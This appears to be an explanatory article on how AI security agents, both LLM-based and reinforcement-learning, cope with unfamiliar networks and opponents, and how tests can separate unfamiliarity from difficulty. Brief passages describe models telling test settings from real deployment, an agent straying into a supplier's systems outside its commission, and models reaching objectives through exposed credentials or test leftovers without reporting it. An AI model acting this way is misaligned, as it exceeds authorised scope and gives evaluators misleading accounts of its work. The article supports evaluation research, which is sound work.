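# How AI agents perform in unfamiliar security situations, and where they fail

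## What counts as an unfamiliar security situation

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions, running tools and reading the results. In computer security, people now use agents for both attack and defense. An attacking agent looks for a flaw in a program, breaks in through it and moves on to the next machine. A defending agent reads alerts, works out what an intruder has done and tries to shut the intruder out. A common view is that these agents do well on narrow, well-defined tasks and get worse when a situation differs from what they learned in training. The best-known source for a similar view is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Whether the view is right depends a good deal on what "differs" means. A server with a new name and a human opponent who changes plan halfway through are both unfamiliar,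 but there is little reason to expect an agent to cope equally well with them.

### Two kinds of agent and one small network

Most agents in the recent literature are LLM agents, in which a large language model (LLM) makes the decisions. The model itself only produces text, so the software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold also runs the commands that the model writes, returns the output and keeps notes when the output grows too long. Changing the scaffold can raise scores considerably. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a popular set of security puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored up to 40%. After five weeks of work on the agent, the same model reached 92%. Scores also depend on the inference budget, which is the number of tokens (fragments of text) or the amount of time or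 money that an agent may use on one attempt. A poor result can therefore be due to the scaffold or the budget more than the model.

A reinforcement learning (RL) agent learns by trial and reward, usually in a simulator. At first it acts more or less at random. It receives a number as a reward when an action helps, and over many rounds it comes to favour the actions that earned rewards. Typically, its input is a fixed list of numbers that describes the network, with no text, and its output is a choice from a fixed list of actions.

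A hypothetical firm of thirty people has a network with a web server that anyone on the internet can reach, thirty laptops, a file server that holds the customer records, a directory server that checks every password, and a log server that records what the other machines do. A firewall lets outsiders reach only the web server. The attacking agent starts outside the network and has to reach the customer records. The defending agent reads the logs and has to notice the attack and stop it.

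Researchers could turn this firm into either a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) or a cyber range. A CTF is a security puzzle that a contestant solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Its author might copy only the firm's web program and put a flag behind a flaw in it. A cyber range is a simulated network of machines for attack or defence exercises, so it would simulate the whole firm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, began by adapting public CTFs. It later built its own ranges because CTFs lacked realism, had limited complexity and represented defensive monitoring badly, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025).

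Ranges are simplified too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's earlier ranges as small, undefended company networks where the attacker already has initial access. For the invented firm, that would mean starting on a staff laptop with nobody reading the logs. Designers often also plant a route to the objective, such as an old administrator password in a forgotten file, so the agent is looking for something that certainly exists.

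Defenders cannot be sure there is an intrusion to find. Suppose the log server shows an accounts clerk's laptop opening the customer records at three in the morning. If an alert draws attention to this, defenders begin incident response, which means investigating the intrusion, containing it and recovering from it. Containment limits the intrusion, for example by cutting the laptop off from the network or disabling the clerk's account. But the clerk may have been working late, and disabling the account would then do harm for no gain. Threat hunting means searching the records for intrusions when no alert has identified one. In larger organisations, a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems and responds to attacks, does both.

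### What "outside the training distribution" means for each agent

An agent's training distribution is the range of situations it learned from and how often each occurred. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the agent meets later. Frequency matters because a situation can appear in training so rarely that the agent learns almost nothing from it.

For an RL agent these terms are exact, because a file lists the simulated networks it trained on and anyone with the file can check whether a given network is there. If the firm's network appeared in training with five hundred different assignments of addresses to machines, a new assignment is outside the training set. How far outside is a harder question, which the list does not settle. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) relies on this property when it trains attacking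 agents on set networks and then tests them on address assignments they have not met. Most of the agents must work with what they learned in training. The meta-learning agents may first update themselves on a few practice rounds in the new network, so it is no longer wholly new to them when scoring starts.

Calling a situation unfamiliar to an LLM agent is a guess, though often a reasonable one. Developers disclose little about their training data, and the public internet contains security manuals, vulnerability reports and many contestants' posted CTF solutions. Researchers have to infer what a model has seen, usually from dates, because a puzzle that was still unpublished when training ended cannot have been in the data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this argument when it entered Claude in seven cybersecurity competitions during 2025. The challenges were new to every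 competitor, so Claude could not have learned the answers in training.

That argument holds for the answers to new puzzles, but not for the techniques used to solve them. When Petrov and Volkov asked human teams how they had kept pace with AI agents in one contest, the players credited long experience and familiarity with the standard techniques for such problems. An LLM trained on thousands of old solutions may well have the same advantage on a puzzle written yesterday. Older puzzles bring the further problem of contamination, the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data, which Bengio and colleagues warn can make benchmark scores overstate what a model can do. Contamination is also hard to rule out, because a model's failure to recite a published solution is only weak evidence that the puzzle was absent from its training data, even though reciting one shows that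 it was present.

### Five kinds of novelty

The simplest change to the firm affects only surface details. The IT manager renames the machines and gives them new addresses, but every flaw stays where it was. An agent is brittle if it loses much of its performance after a change that leaves the underlying problem the same or nearly so. A human attacker would barely notice the new names and addresses, but an RL agent whose input has one slot per address may effectively face a different problem. LLM agents have odd weak points of their own. In a 2025 regional round of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend networks against live attackers, Claude never managed to log in to one server because the server played an animation of an aquarium at every login. According to Anthropic, fish drawn in text characters filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can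 process at once. The scaffold then passed a summary to a fresh copy of Claude, which no longer had the information that it was trying to log in.

Next, the firm replaces its web program with another product, which has a well-documented type of flaw in a different place. This is a new instance of a known type, as are most newly written CTF challenges. Such challenges vary widely in difficulty. Claude solved 32 of 41 at picoCTF 2025, a contest for high-school students, and came 297th of 10,460 teams. A few weeks later it solved none at PlaidCTF, a contest for experts. Bengio and colleagues cite these results as a sign of uneven progress, but novelty alone cannot explain the difference, because both sets of challenges were new and about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none.

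Suppose instead that the firm hires a competent administrator, who installs every update and deletes the forgotten password. The agent now has a problem with no known solution route, because nobody has planted or documented a way in. It may need a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who maintain the software, or it may have to combine several harmless-looking weaknesses in a way that nobody has described. There may also be no way in, and the people running the test can't be sure of that in advance. Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, built its FrontierCyber tests to pose problems like this. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the tests use real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no predefined path. However, some of the challenges only require the agent to exploit a known vulnerability in a realistic system, and those are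 closer to new instances of a known type.

An opponent who adapts creates a different kind of unfamiliar situation, because what the agent established ten minutes earlier can stop being true. For an attacking agent, this happens when an administrator sees the attack, changes the passwords and isolates a laptop. A defending agent faces the same problem when an intruder it has locked out of one laptop comes back through another. Simulators often leave this out. CAGE-2, a contest for RL defenders on a simulated company network, supplies two scripted attackers, one of which takes the same quick route to its target nearly every time. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) calls the top entries "very brittle and overfit to the environment" and adds new scripted attackers to test them. An attacker that the defender has never met is unfamiliar,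 but if it follows a script whatever the defender does, it is better classed as a new instance of a known type. The human attackers at the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition could watch a team's strategy and go after its weak points, which no script in CAGE-2 does.

Finally, an agent may misidentify its setting even when everything about the firm is familiar. For example, an agent commissioned to test the firm's defences might follow a connection into a supplier's computers, assuming they are part of the exercise. A defending agent might also mistake a real intrusion for a drill. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, which makes such errors less remote, since a model that draws this distinction can draw it wrongly. Success rates are a poor measure of this problem because the agent in the supplier's computers might complete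 its task flawlessly.

### The claim and where it comes from

The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a research synthesis guided by over 100 experts, found that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but "cannot yet execute them autonomously". Nobody had reported a real-world attack that AI carried out without human help, from choosing the target through to the theft or damage. In the nearest case, an AI developer said in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in at the critical decisions. According to the report, agents fell short because they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and failed to recover from simple errors.

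Strictly, that finding is about long operations and only partly about unfamiliar ones, for instance where the report adds that results from tests in which a model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker cannot. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk study, is a closer match. It found that agents were significantly less effective when the environment introduced ambiguity, and none of its models completed an attack chain in a new environment that the researchers had assembled from three published vulnerabilities. The next version (2026) found that models quickly solved puzzles of low to medium complexity, consistently failed those that needed long planning, and seldom recovered if their first attempt went wrong. Together, these findings lead to the claim under test, which is that agents succeed at narrow, well-defined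 security tasks but succeed less often as the situation departs from what they were trained on, in both attack and defence.

People often illustrate the claim with a contest run by Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and training. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* gives a tidy account in which AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy, one-step challenges in April 2025, but humans far outperformed them on the final multi-step ones.

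The organisers' accounts do not support this. The contest took place on 14–16 March 2025, not in April, when Hack The Box published the results. Petrov and Volkov chose the difficulty so that an earlier agent of theirs would solve about half of the 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering tasks, and four of the seven agents in their table solved 19. (Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts five of eight.) That leaves one unsolved challenge, not the several that the later account describes. Only about 14% of the human teams solved it, according to Anthropic, so the agents' failure on it is weak evidence for a general weakness. Hack The Box did not know why the agents had failed, but guessed that the solver may have needed to inspect the program while it ran, or that the code may have been too heavily disguised.

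A week later, at a second contest called Cyber Apocalypse, the best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, and a Palisade entry that had solved 19 of 20 in the first contest solved 5. Petrov and Volkov attribute the drop to the scaffold, which they had not designed to interact with external machines, as about two thirds of the new challenges required. Humans still had an edge in November 2025, when a human team finished all 36 challenges at a Hack The Box contest and the best AI-augmented team finished 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

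As late as June 2026, the claim still seemed to hold for long attacks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested frontier systems on realistic ranges, called them "far from reliable end-to-end attackers", and found large differences between runs. Results from late 2026 contest this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models compromised a hardened simulated network with no planted route in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to the attack. We can therefore infer little from this result about how agents perform against opponents who adapt, and nothing about how well agents defend.

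## How a test can separate unfamiliarity from difficulty

The simplest way to test the claim is to give an agent two sets of tasks, one like those it learned from and one unlike them, and to compare how often it succeeds. The difference is the generalisation gap:

G = S(familiar) − S(unfamiliar)

Here S is the share of tasks in a set that the agent solves. The claim predicts a large G, but G would also be large if the unfamiliar tasks were simply harder. They often are, because people tend to write new security tests once agents begin to solve the old ones. Difficulty alone probably explains the huge difference between Claude's results at picoCTF and PlaidCTF.

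One way to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty is to change a puzzle's surface details but keep its security flaw, so that the old and new versions are about equally hard. This works for the mildest kind of novelty, but a hardened network with no known way in has no familiar version to compare it with. Researchers then need another measure of difficulty, and they usually use how well people do on the same tasks.

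### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent attempts 100 familiar tasks and solves 90, then attempts 100 unfamiliar tasks and solves 60. G is 30 percentage points. For a success rate p on n tasks, the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the two rates add up. The 95% margin of error is therefore

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 points either way. The agent clearly did worse on the second set.

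Now suppose people attempt each of the same 200 tasks once, and solve 80 of the first hundred and 55 of the second. Their success rate drops by 25 points, which suggests that the second set is harder for anyone. The agent's rate dropped by 30 points, which leaves 5 points that unfamiliarity might explain. But this 5-point figure is calculated from four measured rates, and their combined sampling error is about 17 points either way. The true difference could be anything from −12 to 22 points, so the test can't show whether unfamiliarity hurt the agent.

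These margins assume that all 400 results are independent, meaning that one result gives no information about another. In practice, they rarely are. If twenty of the unfamiliar tasks are variants of one flaw, an agent that misses the flaw will fail all twenty, and the real margin is wider than the calculated one. Tasks that are hard for people are often hard for agents too, so comparing the two task by task can narrow the margin. Adding tasks would also narrow it, but cutting it from 17 points to 5 would take about 1,100 tasks of each kind.

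How much more the agent declined than the people also depends on the scale. The agent's success rate fell by slightly more percentage points than the people's. The agent's odds of success (successes per failure) fell from 9 to 1.5, a factor of six, while the people's fell from 4 to about 1.2, a factor of just over three. With samples this small, chance could explain that difference too, but in a larger test the two scales might support different conclusions. Neither scale is inherently correct, so researchers should choose one before they see the results.

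### What human participants can tell us

Subtracting the human drop in performance from the agents' drop makes sense only if extra difficulty affects people and agents about equally, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) analyzes results from 958 human teams and 120 teams of AI agents with human oversight in NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box contest with 36 challenges at four difficulty levels. The AI teams' advantage was largest on medium challenges and shrank on the hardest ones. If a researcher used the medium challenges as the familiar set and the hardest as the unfamiliar set, the agents' performance would therefore drop more than people's, even if every challenge were equally new to the agents.

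The comparison also depends on which people are included. Across all NeuroGrid participants, AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate, but among the top 5% the ratio was 1.69. The new tasks may also be unfamiliar to the people, and subtracting their drop in performance would then remove part of the effect of unfamiliarity that the test is meant to measure.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the more careful human baselines. RAND, a research organisation, published the study, which AISI commissioned to find out whether access to AI helps less skilled people carry out attacks. The randomised trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, only half of whom could use AI tools. Participants worked on three attack chains, each a sequence of steps that ends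 in a complete attack, with tasks in network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two Claude models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Nearly all participants failed to complete the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but the effects on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. Refusals may have held the AI group back. Half of its members had a model decline a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

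Several of the same researchers then gave the challenges to agents in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They used Claude Code, a scaffold that lets a Claude model run commands on a computer, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Human participants had eight hours, but the agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than US$20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human operators did little beyond working around hung processes.

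This is strong evidence that the tasks had become easy for agents while remaining hard for novices and fairly technical users. It provides little evidence about experts, because the trial wasn't designed to study them. We also can't separate how much of the improvement came from letting the model act and how much came from the model itself, because the human participants had chatbots from 2025 and the agents ran on models from 2026. The trial used a single set of tasks, not divided into familiar and unfamiliar ones, so nobody can calculate a generalisation gap from it.

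Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a target system. This is worrying for anyone whose systems were only partly repaired after a break-in. It is also a problem for testers, because unless they restore the target between attempts, one agent's result is not independent of the previous agent's.

### How much the agent may spend

A low score on unfamiliar tasks may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) studied this with up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity. Those two were a suite of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million. Each model made five separate attempts at each task, and when its notes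 grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older ones with a summary.

All ten models that attempted the CTFs were still improving at 50 million tokens, by the low standard of one percentage point for every tenfold increase in the budget. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the token limit. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, whereas the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, increasing the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

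A larger token budget can make a large difference on hard security tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so most of the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

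This pattern has a consequence for the generalisation gap. Suppose that success on familiar tasks rises by c points with each doubling of the budget, and that unfamiliar tasks of the same kind need m times as many tokens because the agent has to explore more. At any fixed budget in that range, the gap will be

G = c × log₂(m)

With invented values of 5 points for c and 4 for m, G is 10 points. Four times the token budget would close this gap, so unfamiliarity makes the agent need more tokens but doesn't remove its ability to solve any of the tasks. A test can distinguish this from a real limit on what the agent can do by plotting success against tokens for both sets, but not by measuring success at a single budget.

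A fixed token budget limits agents most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the minimum number of tokens any agent needed to solve a task rises with the time the task would take a skilled person. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate needs some caution because it exceeds the length of the longest task in the suite, which AISI says takes 12 hours.

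Agents in these security tests could also tell whether they had succeeded, either by obtaining the flag or from a confirmation message. AISI suggests that larger budgets help most where an agent can check its own work, and may help less where feedback is missing, delayed or unreliable. A defender deciding whether an intruder controls the clerk's laptop gets no such confirmation, so the budget effects found in attack tests may not carry over to that kind of work.

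The scaffold can distort a comparison in much the same way. Palisade attributed the drop in its entry's scores between two contests to the scaffold, but someone who looked only at the scores might have blamed the model. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, which makes their comparisons between models fairer but leaves open how much a specialised scaffold would improve performance.

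### One success or five

Agents do not behave identically on every attempt, so a test also has to define what counts as solving a task. Return to the invented agent, and suppose now that it has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at a familiar task and a 60% chance on every attempt at an unfamiliar one. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. With five attempts:

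| What counts as solving a task | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| At least one success in five | nearly 100% | 99% | 1 point |
| Success on all five | 59% | 8% | 51 points |

The same agent has almost no gap or a very large one, depending on the rule. The appropriate rule depends on whether failed attempts have negative consequences.

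If the agent instead always solved 60 of the unfamiliar tasks and never solved the other 40, all three rules in the table would give 60% for that set. Either agent could average 60% over one attempt per task, which is a good reason to repeat each task and publish the results task by task.

McFadyen and colleagues did this for the CTFs, counting a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its five attempts succeeded. In their regression, reach on tasks of average difficulty rose by 49 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, released about a year apart. The success rate on tasks already within reach rose by about 22 points. Both gains were concentrated on the harder tasks.

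Repeated attempts also use tokens, so a fair comparison holds the total number of tokens constant. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, splitting a fixed budget into ten short attempts raised the average success rate from 66% to 72%, but only when the total budget was close to the maximum. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

Some published scores are best-of-several results, though they don't look like it. *BSides 2026* (Underhill, 2026) covers a conference talk in which the researcher Tarun Koyalwar compared models on 54 web applications. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together solved 52 of the 54, and closed models together solved 48. Each total counts an application if any model in the group solved it, so adding models can raise the total but never lower it. The totals therefore don't show that a typical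 open-weight model was better than a typical closed one.

### Partial credit and tests at the extremes

G is zero if an agent fails every task in both sets or solves every task in both. In either case, the tasks are too hard or too easy for the test to detect an effect of unfamiliarity, so the zero doesn't show that there is none.

Partial credit is meant to address the first problem. DeepRed, the benchmark in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), sets checkpoints on the way to each flag, because agents complete whole challenges so rarely that pass-or-fail scoring would give little information. A language model summarizes the record of each attempt, and the benchmark scores the summary against the checkpoints. *ReproBench* (2026) asks agents to reproduce 30 published vulnerabilities from scratch and awards up to 100 points across six phases. A language model does the scoring here too,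 and it is allowed to give credit only for something concrete the agent left in its workspace.

A score by phase is more informative than a total because it can show where the agent gets into trouble. For example, the agent may set up the vulnerable program as well as ever but lose points when triggering the flaw. However, how many points to give each phase is a matter of judgement. An agent with 60 points has not necessarily done 60% of the work, and if everything depends on the last step, it may be no closer to finishing than one with 40. Designers also need to know the route in advance to set checkpoints. An agent that finds another way in may pass none of them, which makes the method least suitable for the most unfamiliar situations. A scoring model can also make mistakes, particularly when it reads an incomplete summary.

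Tests of attack skills are now more often too easy than too hard. On the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so AISI can't say how much longer a task would have to be before they began to fail. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of Armadin, a company that sells AI-driven security testing, says his firm had concluded by late 2025 that public benchmarks were "totally saturated". He has a commercial interest in that view, but RAND's results point the same way. On RAND's harder chains, people scored close to zero and the agents scored the maximum, so we know the agents were better but not by how much.

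### Reading the action record

Researchers can find out why an attempt failed from the agent's action record, which lists the commands it ran, the output it received and usually the text in which it planned its next step. Models in Koyalwar's study often identified the right vulnerability, and sometimes named its exact catalogue entry, but then sent a malformed request. Others kept attacking the wrong machine after finding the right one earlier in the session. A success rate doesn't distinguish these failures from an attempt in which the model had no idea what to look for. Only that kind of attempt suggests that the model lacked the necessary knowledge, and a better scaffold or a second attempt might be enough to fix the other failures.

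The record can also show how an agent succeeded. According to Underhill, many models in Koyalwar's tests skipped the systematic survey a human tester would do, guessed the type of flaw from the way the application behaved, and were often right. This is efficient when the application resembles thousands of others. It might fail when an application's behavior suggests the wrong flaw, and a reader couldn't tell that from a high score on ordinary applications.

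A success should not count if the model reached the objective through exposed credentials or leftovers of the test itself. Koyalwar found models that had done this, often without recognising or reporting it, and ordinary scoring recorded these cases as successful attacks. Such shortcuts can change the generalisation gap, because an older set of tasks may contain more of them than a new one. If ten of the invented agent's 90 familiar successes had come from shortcuts, and none of its 60 unfamiliar ones had, excluding them would lower its success rate on familiar tasks to 80% and reduce the gap from 30 points to 20. The agent's excess drop over the human participants would then be −5 points.

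## Simulated networks altered after training

Simulators allow the cleanest tests of how agents handle unfamiliar situations, because researchers can change one thing at a time. RL agents also depend on simulators for practice. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, mention a small network of virtual machines on which one practice attack took 20 to 30 minutes, so a million attacks in a row would take several decades.

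### One company network, six sets of addresses

*Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* alters its network after training less than the other tests on attacking agents do. It uses NetSecGame, a free simulator, to model a small company with five staff machines, five servers and a firewall that lets the staff machines reach only three of the servers. The attacker starts on a random staff machine, and nobody defends the network. To win, the attacker has to get into the server network, find the server with the right data, take control of it and copy the data to a computer on the internet, all within 100 actions.

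The researchers made six versions of this network that differed only in the addresses of the machines and subnets. The learning agents trained on five versions and then attempted the sixth. The same attack works in all six, so the sixth is no harder than the others. Only the two meta-learning agents, MAML and Reptile, could adapt to the sixth before scoring began.

| Agent | Means of coping with new addresses | Success on familiar addresses | Success on new addresses |
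|---|---|---|---|
| Random valid actions | None needed | – | 6% |
| DQN, two variants | None | 25% and 35% | 2% and 2–3% |
| DDQN | None | 100% (the paper also gives 0%) | 0% |
| Reptile | Practice on the new network | Unstable in training | 3% |
| MAML | Practice on the new network | 35–42% | 40% |
| Conceptual Q-learning | Describes machines by role | 95% in four of five training runs | 66% |
| LLM-BERT | LLM analysis, smaller trained models | 52% | 52% |
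| ReAct | LLM prompting, no training | – | 95% |

DDQN is the clearest example of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that depends on concrete addresses. A pretrained language model turns the simulator's description of the network, including its addresses, into a list of numbers, and a neural network uses those numbers to estimate the value of each action. The language model treats a new address as different text. When the researchers plotted the numbers for one network under four address ranges, they got four separate clusters. After renumbering, the agent therefore received inputs far from any it had learned to act on, even though every machine had kept its role and its flaws.

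The paper gives inconsistent figures for the agent's success rate on familiar addresses. It reports a fall from 100% on those addresses to zero on the sixth network, but its analysis of the agent's behaviour puts both rates at zero. If the analysis is right, the agent had not learned the task, and its failure on the sixth network cannot be attributed to the change of addresses.

Dependence on addresses may explain DDQN's failure, but it can't fully explain DQN's, because the DQN agents' input contains no addresses. It consists of 12 numbers for each possible action, such as how many services a machine runs and whether the attacker already controls it. The DQN agents still did worse on the new addresses than an agent choosing at random. Part of the reason may be that RL agents take some random actions during training, to discover new options, and the researchers switched this off for the test.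 On a single network whose addresses never changed, the two variants won 48% and 52% of attempts late in training but only 25% and 35% in the test. The training also differed, since the agents tested on familiar addresses had trained on one network and those tested on unfamiliar addresses had trained on five.

### Three ways to reduce the loss

The conceptual agent replaces each address with a description, such as "a machine with port 22 open". It learns from these descriptions which actions work, and a translator turns its choice into a command for a real address. The agent won 66% of attempts on the sixth network, averaged over 100 random seeds. This was the best result among the agents that learned by trial and reward, though it took 331,000 training episodes.

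In principle, an agent that never sees an address should lose nothing when the addresses change. The translator makes errors, because when several machines fit one description it usually picks one at random, but it did the same during training. Some of the apparent 30-point loss may come from the way training ended. The researchers stopped a run as soon as its success rate reached 95%, which is more likely to happen on a lucky evaluation, so that figure may overstate how well the agent performed before the change.

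Meta-learning trains an agent to adjust quickly. MAML, a standard method, searches for starting settings from which a few updates on a new network will produce a good policy. The MAML agent used the same 12 numbers as DQN, had 150 practice attempts on the sixth network and then won 40% of the next 350. Its success rate was about the same at the end of training, so the new addresses barely affected its performance, but it was never a strong attacker. Reptile, a similar method that needs less computation, did not learn reliably. A real intruder would also struggle to make 150 practice attempts inside a victim's network undetected.

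ReAct, the most successful agent, was not trained on any of the six networks. Its model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reads the rules, a description of what the attacker has discovered so far and the results of its last ten actions, and chooses the next action. An address is only a label in that text, and the model can work out what the machine is for from the surrounding description. ReAct won 250 of 263 attempts (95%) on the sixth network. The paper reports a standard deviation of 22 points for this result and treats it as a sign of instability, but any agent that wins 95% of the time has that standard deviation, because each attempt scores either 0 or 100. The margin of error on the success rate, at 95% confidence, is under 3 points.

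That margin covers only this one set of addresses. ReAct's success varied substantially among the other five networks even though they are all equally hard, so the addresses may affect an LLM agent too. A different sixth network might have given a noticeably different figure.

The task was probably not new to the model either. Published accounts of intrusions describe the same sequence of scanning, breaking in and copying data out, and NetSecGame's code has been public since 2023, two years before OpenAI released the model. Renumbering did little harm to this agent, but that does not show it would cope with an unfamiliar kind of network.

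### Repetition and invalid actions

ReAct lost 13 times, 12 of them after using up its allowance of invalid actions. These attempts lasted 96 actions on average because the agent kept issuing commands that the simulator could not accept. It also repeated itself more when it lost. The researchers compared the types of action each agent chose at each step and found that ReAct still went through the stages of the attack in a sensible order on the new addresses, while the failing RL agents mostly stayed at the scanning stage. ReAct's losses therefore look more like errors in carrying out a plan than the lack of one, like the malformed requests Koyalwar found in his tests of web applications.

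LLM-BERT had the same problem more often. In this hybrid, the LLM analyses the situation and smaller language models, trained on records of ReAct's play on the five training networks, choose the action. Its success rate hardly changed on the sixth network, which had new addresses (52.2% to 51.6%), but its successful attempts took 29 actions on average instead of 13. In failed attempts, it often repeated similar actions without making progress.

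### Defenders in the CAGE simulator

Four years earlier, Wolk and colleagues at Apple had found similar weaknesses in defenders. They entered six RL agents in the CAGE-2 contest, and the best came second. The contest network has 13 machines in three subnets. A defender loses points for each machine the attacker controls. It also loses points for each machine it restores, because restoring interrupts people's work. A perfect score is zero. After the contest, the team changed the network without retraining the agents. The table gives total scores for the second-placed agent, which takes a vote among many policies, and for a single policy called Tuned PPO.

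| Change to the network | Second-placed agent | Tuned PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | −57 | −73 |
| Four staff machines swapped, attacker's route changed | −166 | −95 |
| Two servers swapped | −172 | −166 |
| Extra routes for the attacker | −71 | −74 |

In a swap, two machines exchange names, so each name now refers to a machine with a different operating system. The agents' input reserved a fixed set of bits for each named machine, so they kept treating the new machine like the old one. One of their main tactics was setting up decoys, which are fake services that distract an attacker. Each decoy works only on particular operating systems, so after the servers were swapped, the agents were probably putting the wrong decoys on them. Adding routes hurt the agents' performance much less. Wolk and colleagues consider that change the most realistic of the three, because a defender usually knows what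 its machines are but may not know every path between them.

The second-placed agent's penalty tripled when the servers swapped places, but it was still small compared with the penalty for doing nothing. A defender that does nothing scores about −3,100, and one that follows a simple rule for restoring machines scores about −820. The agent avoided 98% of the do-nothing penalty before the swap and 94% after it, so it still did far better than the simple rule.

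The team also kept the network the same and changed the attacker. The original attacker, Meander, explores one subnet at a time and doesn't return to machines it has already broken into. The new one may attack any known machine, including those it already controls, which wastes turns. Defenders that do nothing, act at random or follow the simple rule all scored better against this less efficient attacker, but five of the six trained agents scored worse, with penalties 11% to 65% higher. They had learned to defend against a particular pattern of attack, and the new attacker sometimes returned to machines it had lost.

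Tuned PPO coped best with the swapped staff machines and worst with the new attacker, so an agent's robustness to one change may be a poor predictor of its robustness to another. The sixth agent improved by 27% against the new attacker, but it had started as the weakest of the six.

### Treating machines as a set or a graph

A fixed-size input explains much of this. If a defending agent receives four facts about each of the hypothetical firm's 34 machines, including the laptops, its input is a list of 136 numbers. The first four always describe the web server, the next four the directory server, and so on. The neural network has separate weights for each position in the list, so it stores what it learns about the directory server in the weights for those four positions. If the firm swaps two machines, the agent applies what it learned about each one to the other. If the firm buys another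 laptop, the input has no positions for it, and the network has no output for an action such as "restore laptop 31". The agent can't run until someone builds a larger network and trains it again.

The alternative is to use one set of weights for every machine. If xᵢ stands for the facts about machine i, the agent can score each machine as a target for action with

scoreᵢ = g(xᵢ, Σⱼ φ(xⱼ))

The function φ summarises one machine, the sum combines the summaries for the whole network, and g uses this total and the machine's own facts to score how useful acting on that machine would be. Swapping two machines only swaps their scores, and a new laptop adds one term to the sum. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, replaces the plain sum with a weighted one and learns how much weight to give each of the other machines when scoring a given machine. Message-passing networks treat the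 machines as a graph and sum only over those directly connected to machine i. They repeat this several times, so information spreads along the connections.

These designs let a policy run on any network but don't guarantee that it will perform well. A policy trained only with totals summed over ten machines may have to process much larger totals on a network of forty.

*Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2024) compares a Transformer policy of this kind with a conventional fixed-input policy in Yawning Titan, a very simple simulator, on networks of 10, 20 and 40 machines. Both policies learned well when the network stayed the same throughout training. When every training episode used a new random network, the fixed-input policy struggled to learn, but the Transformer did about as well as it had on a fixed network.

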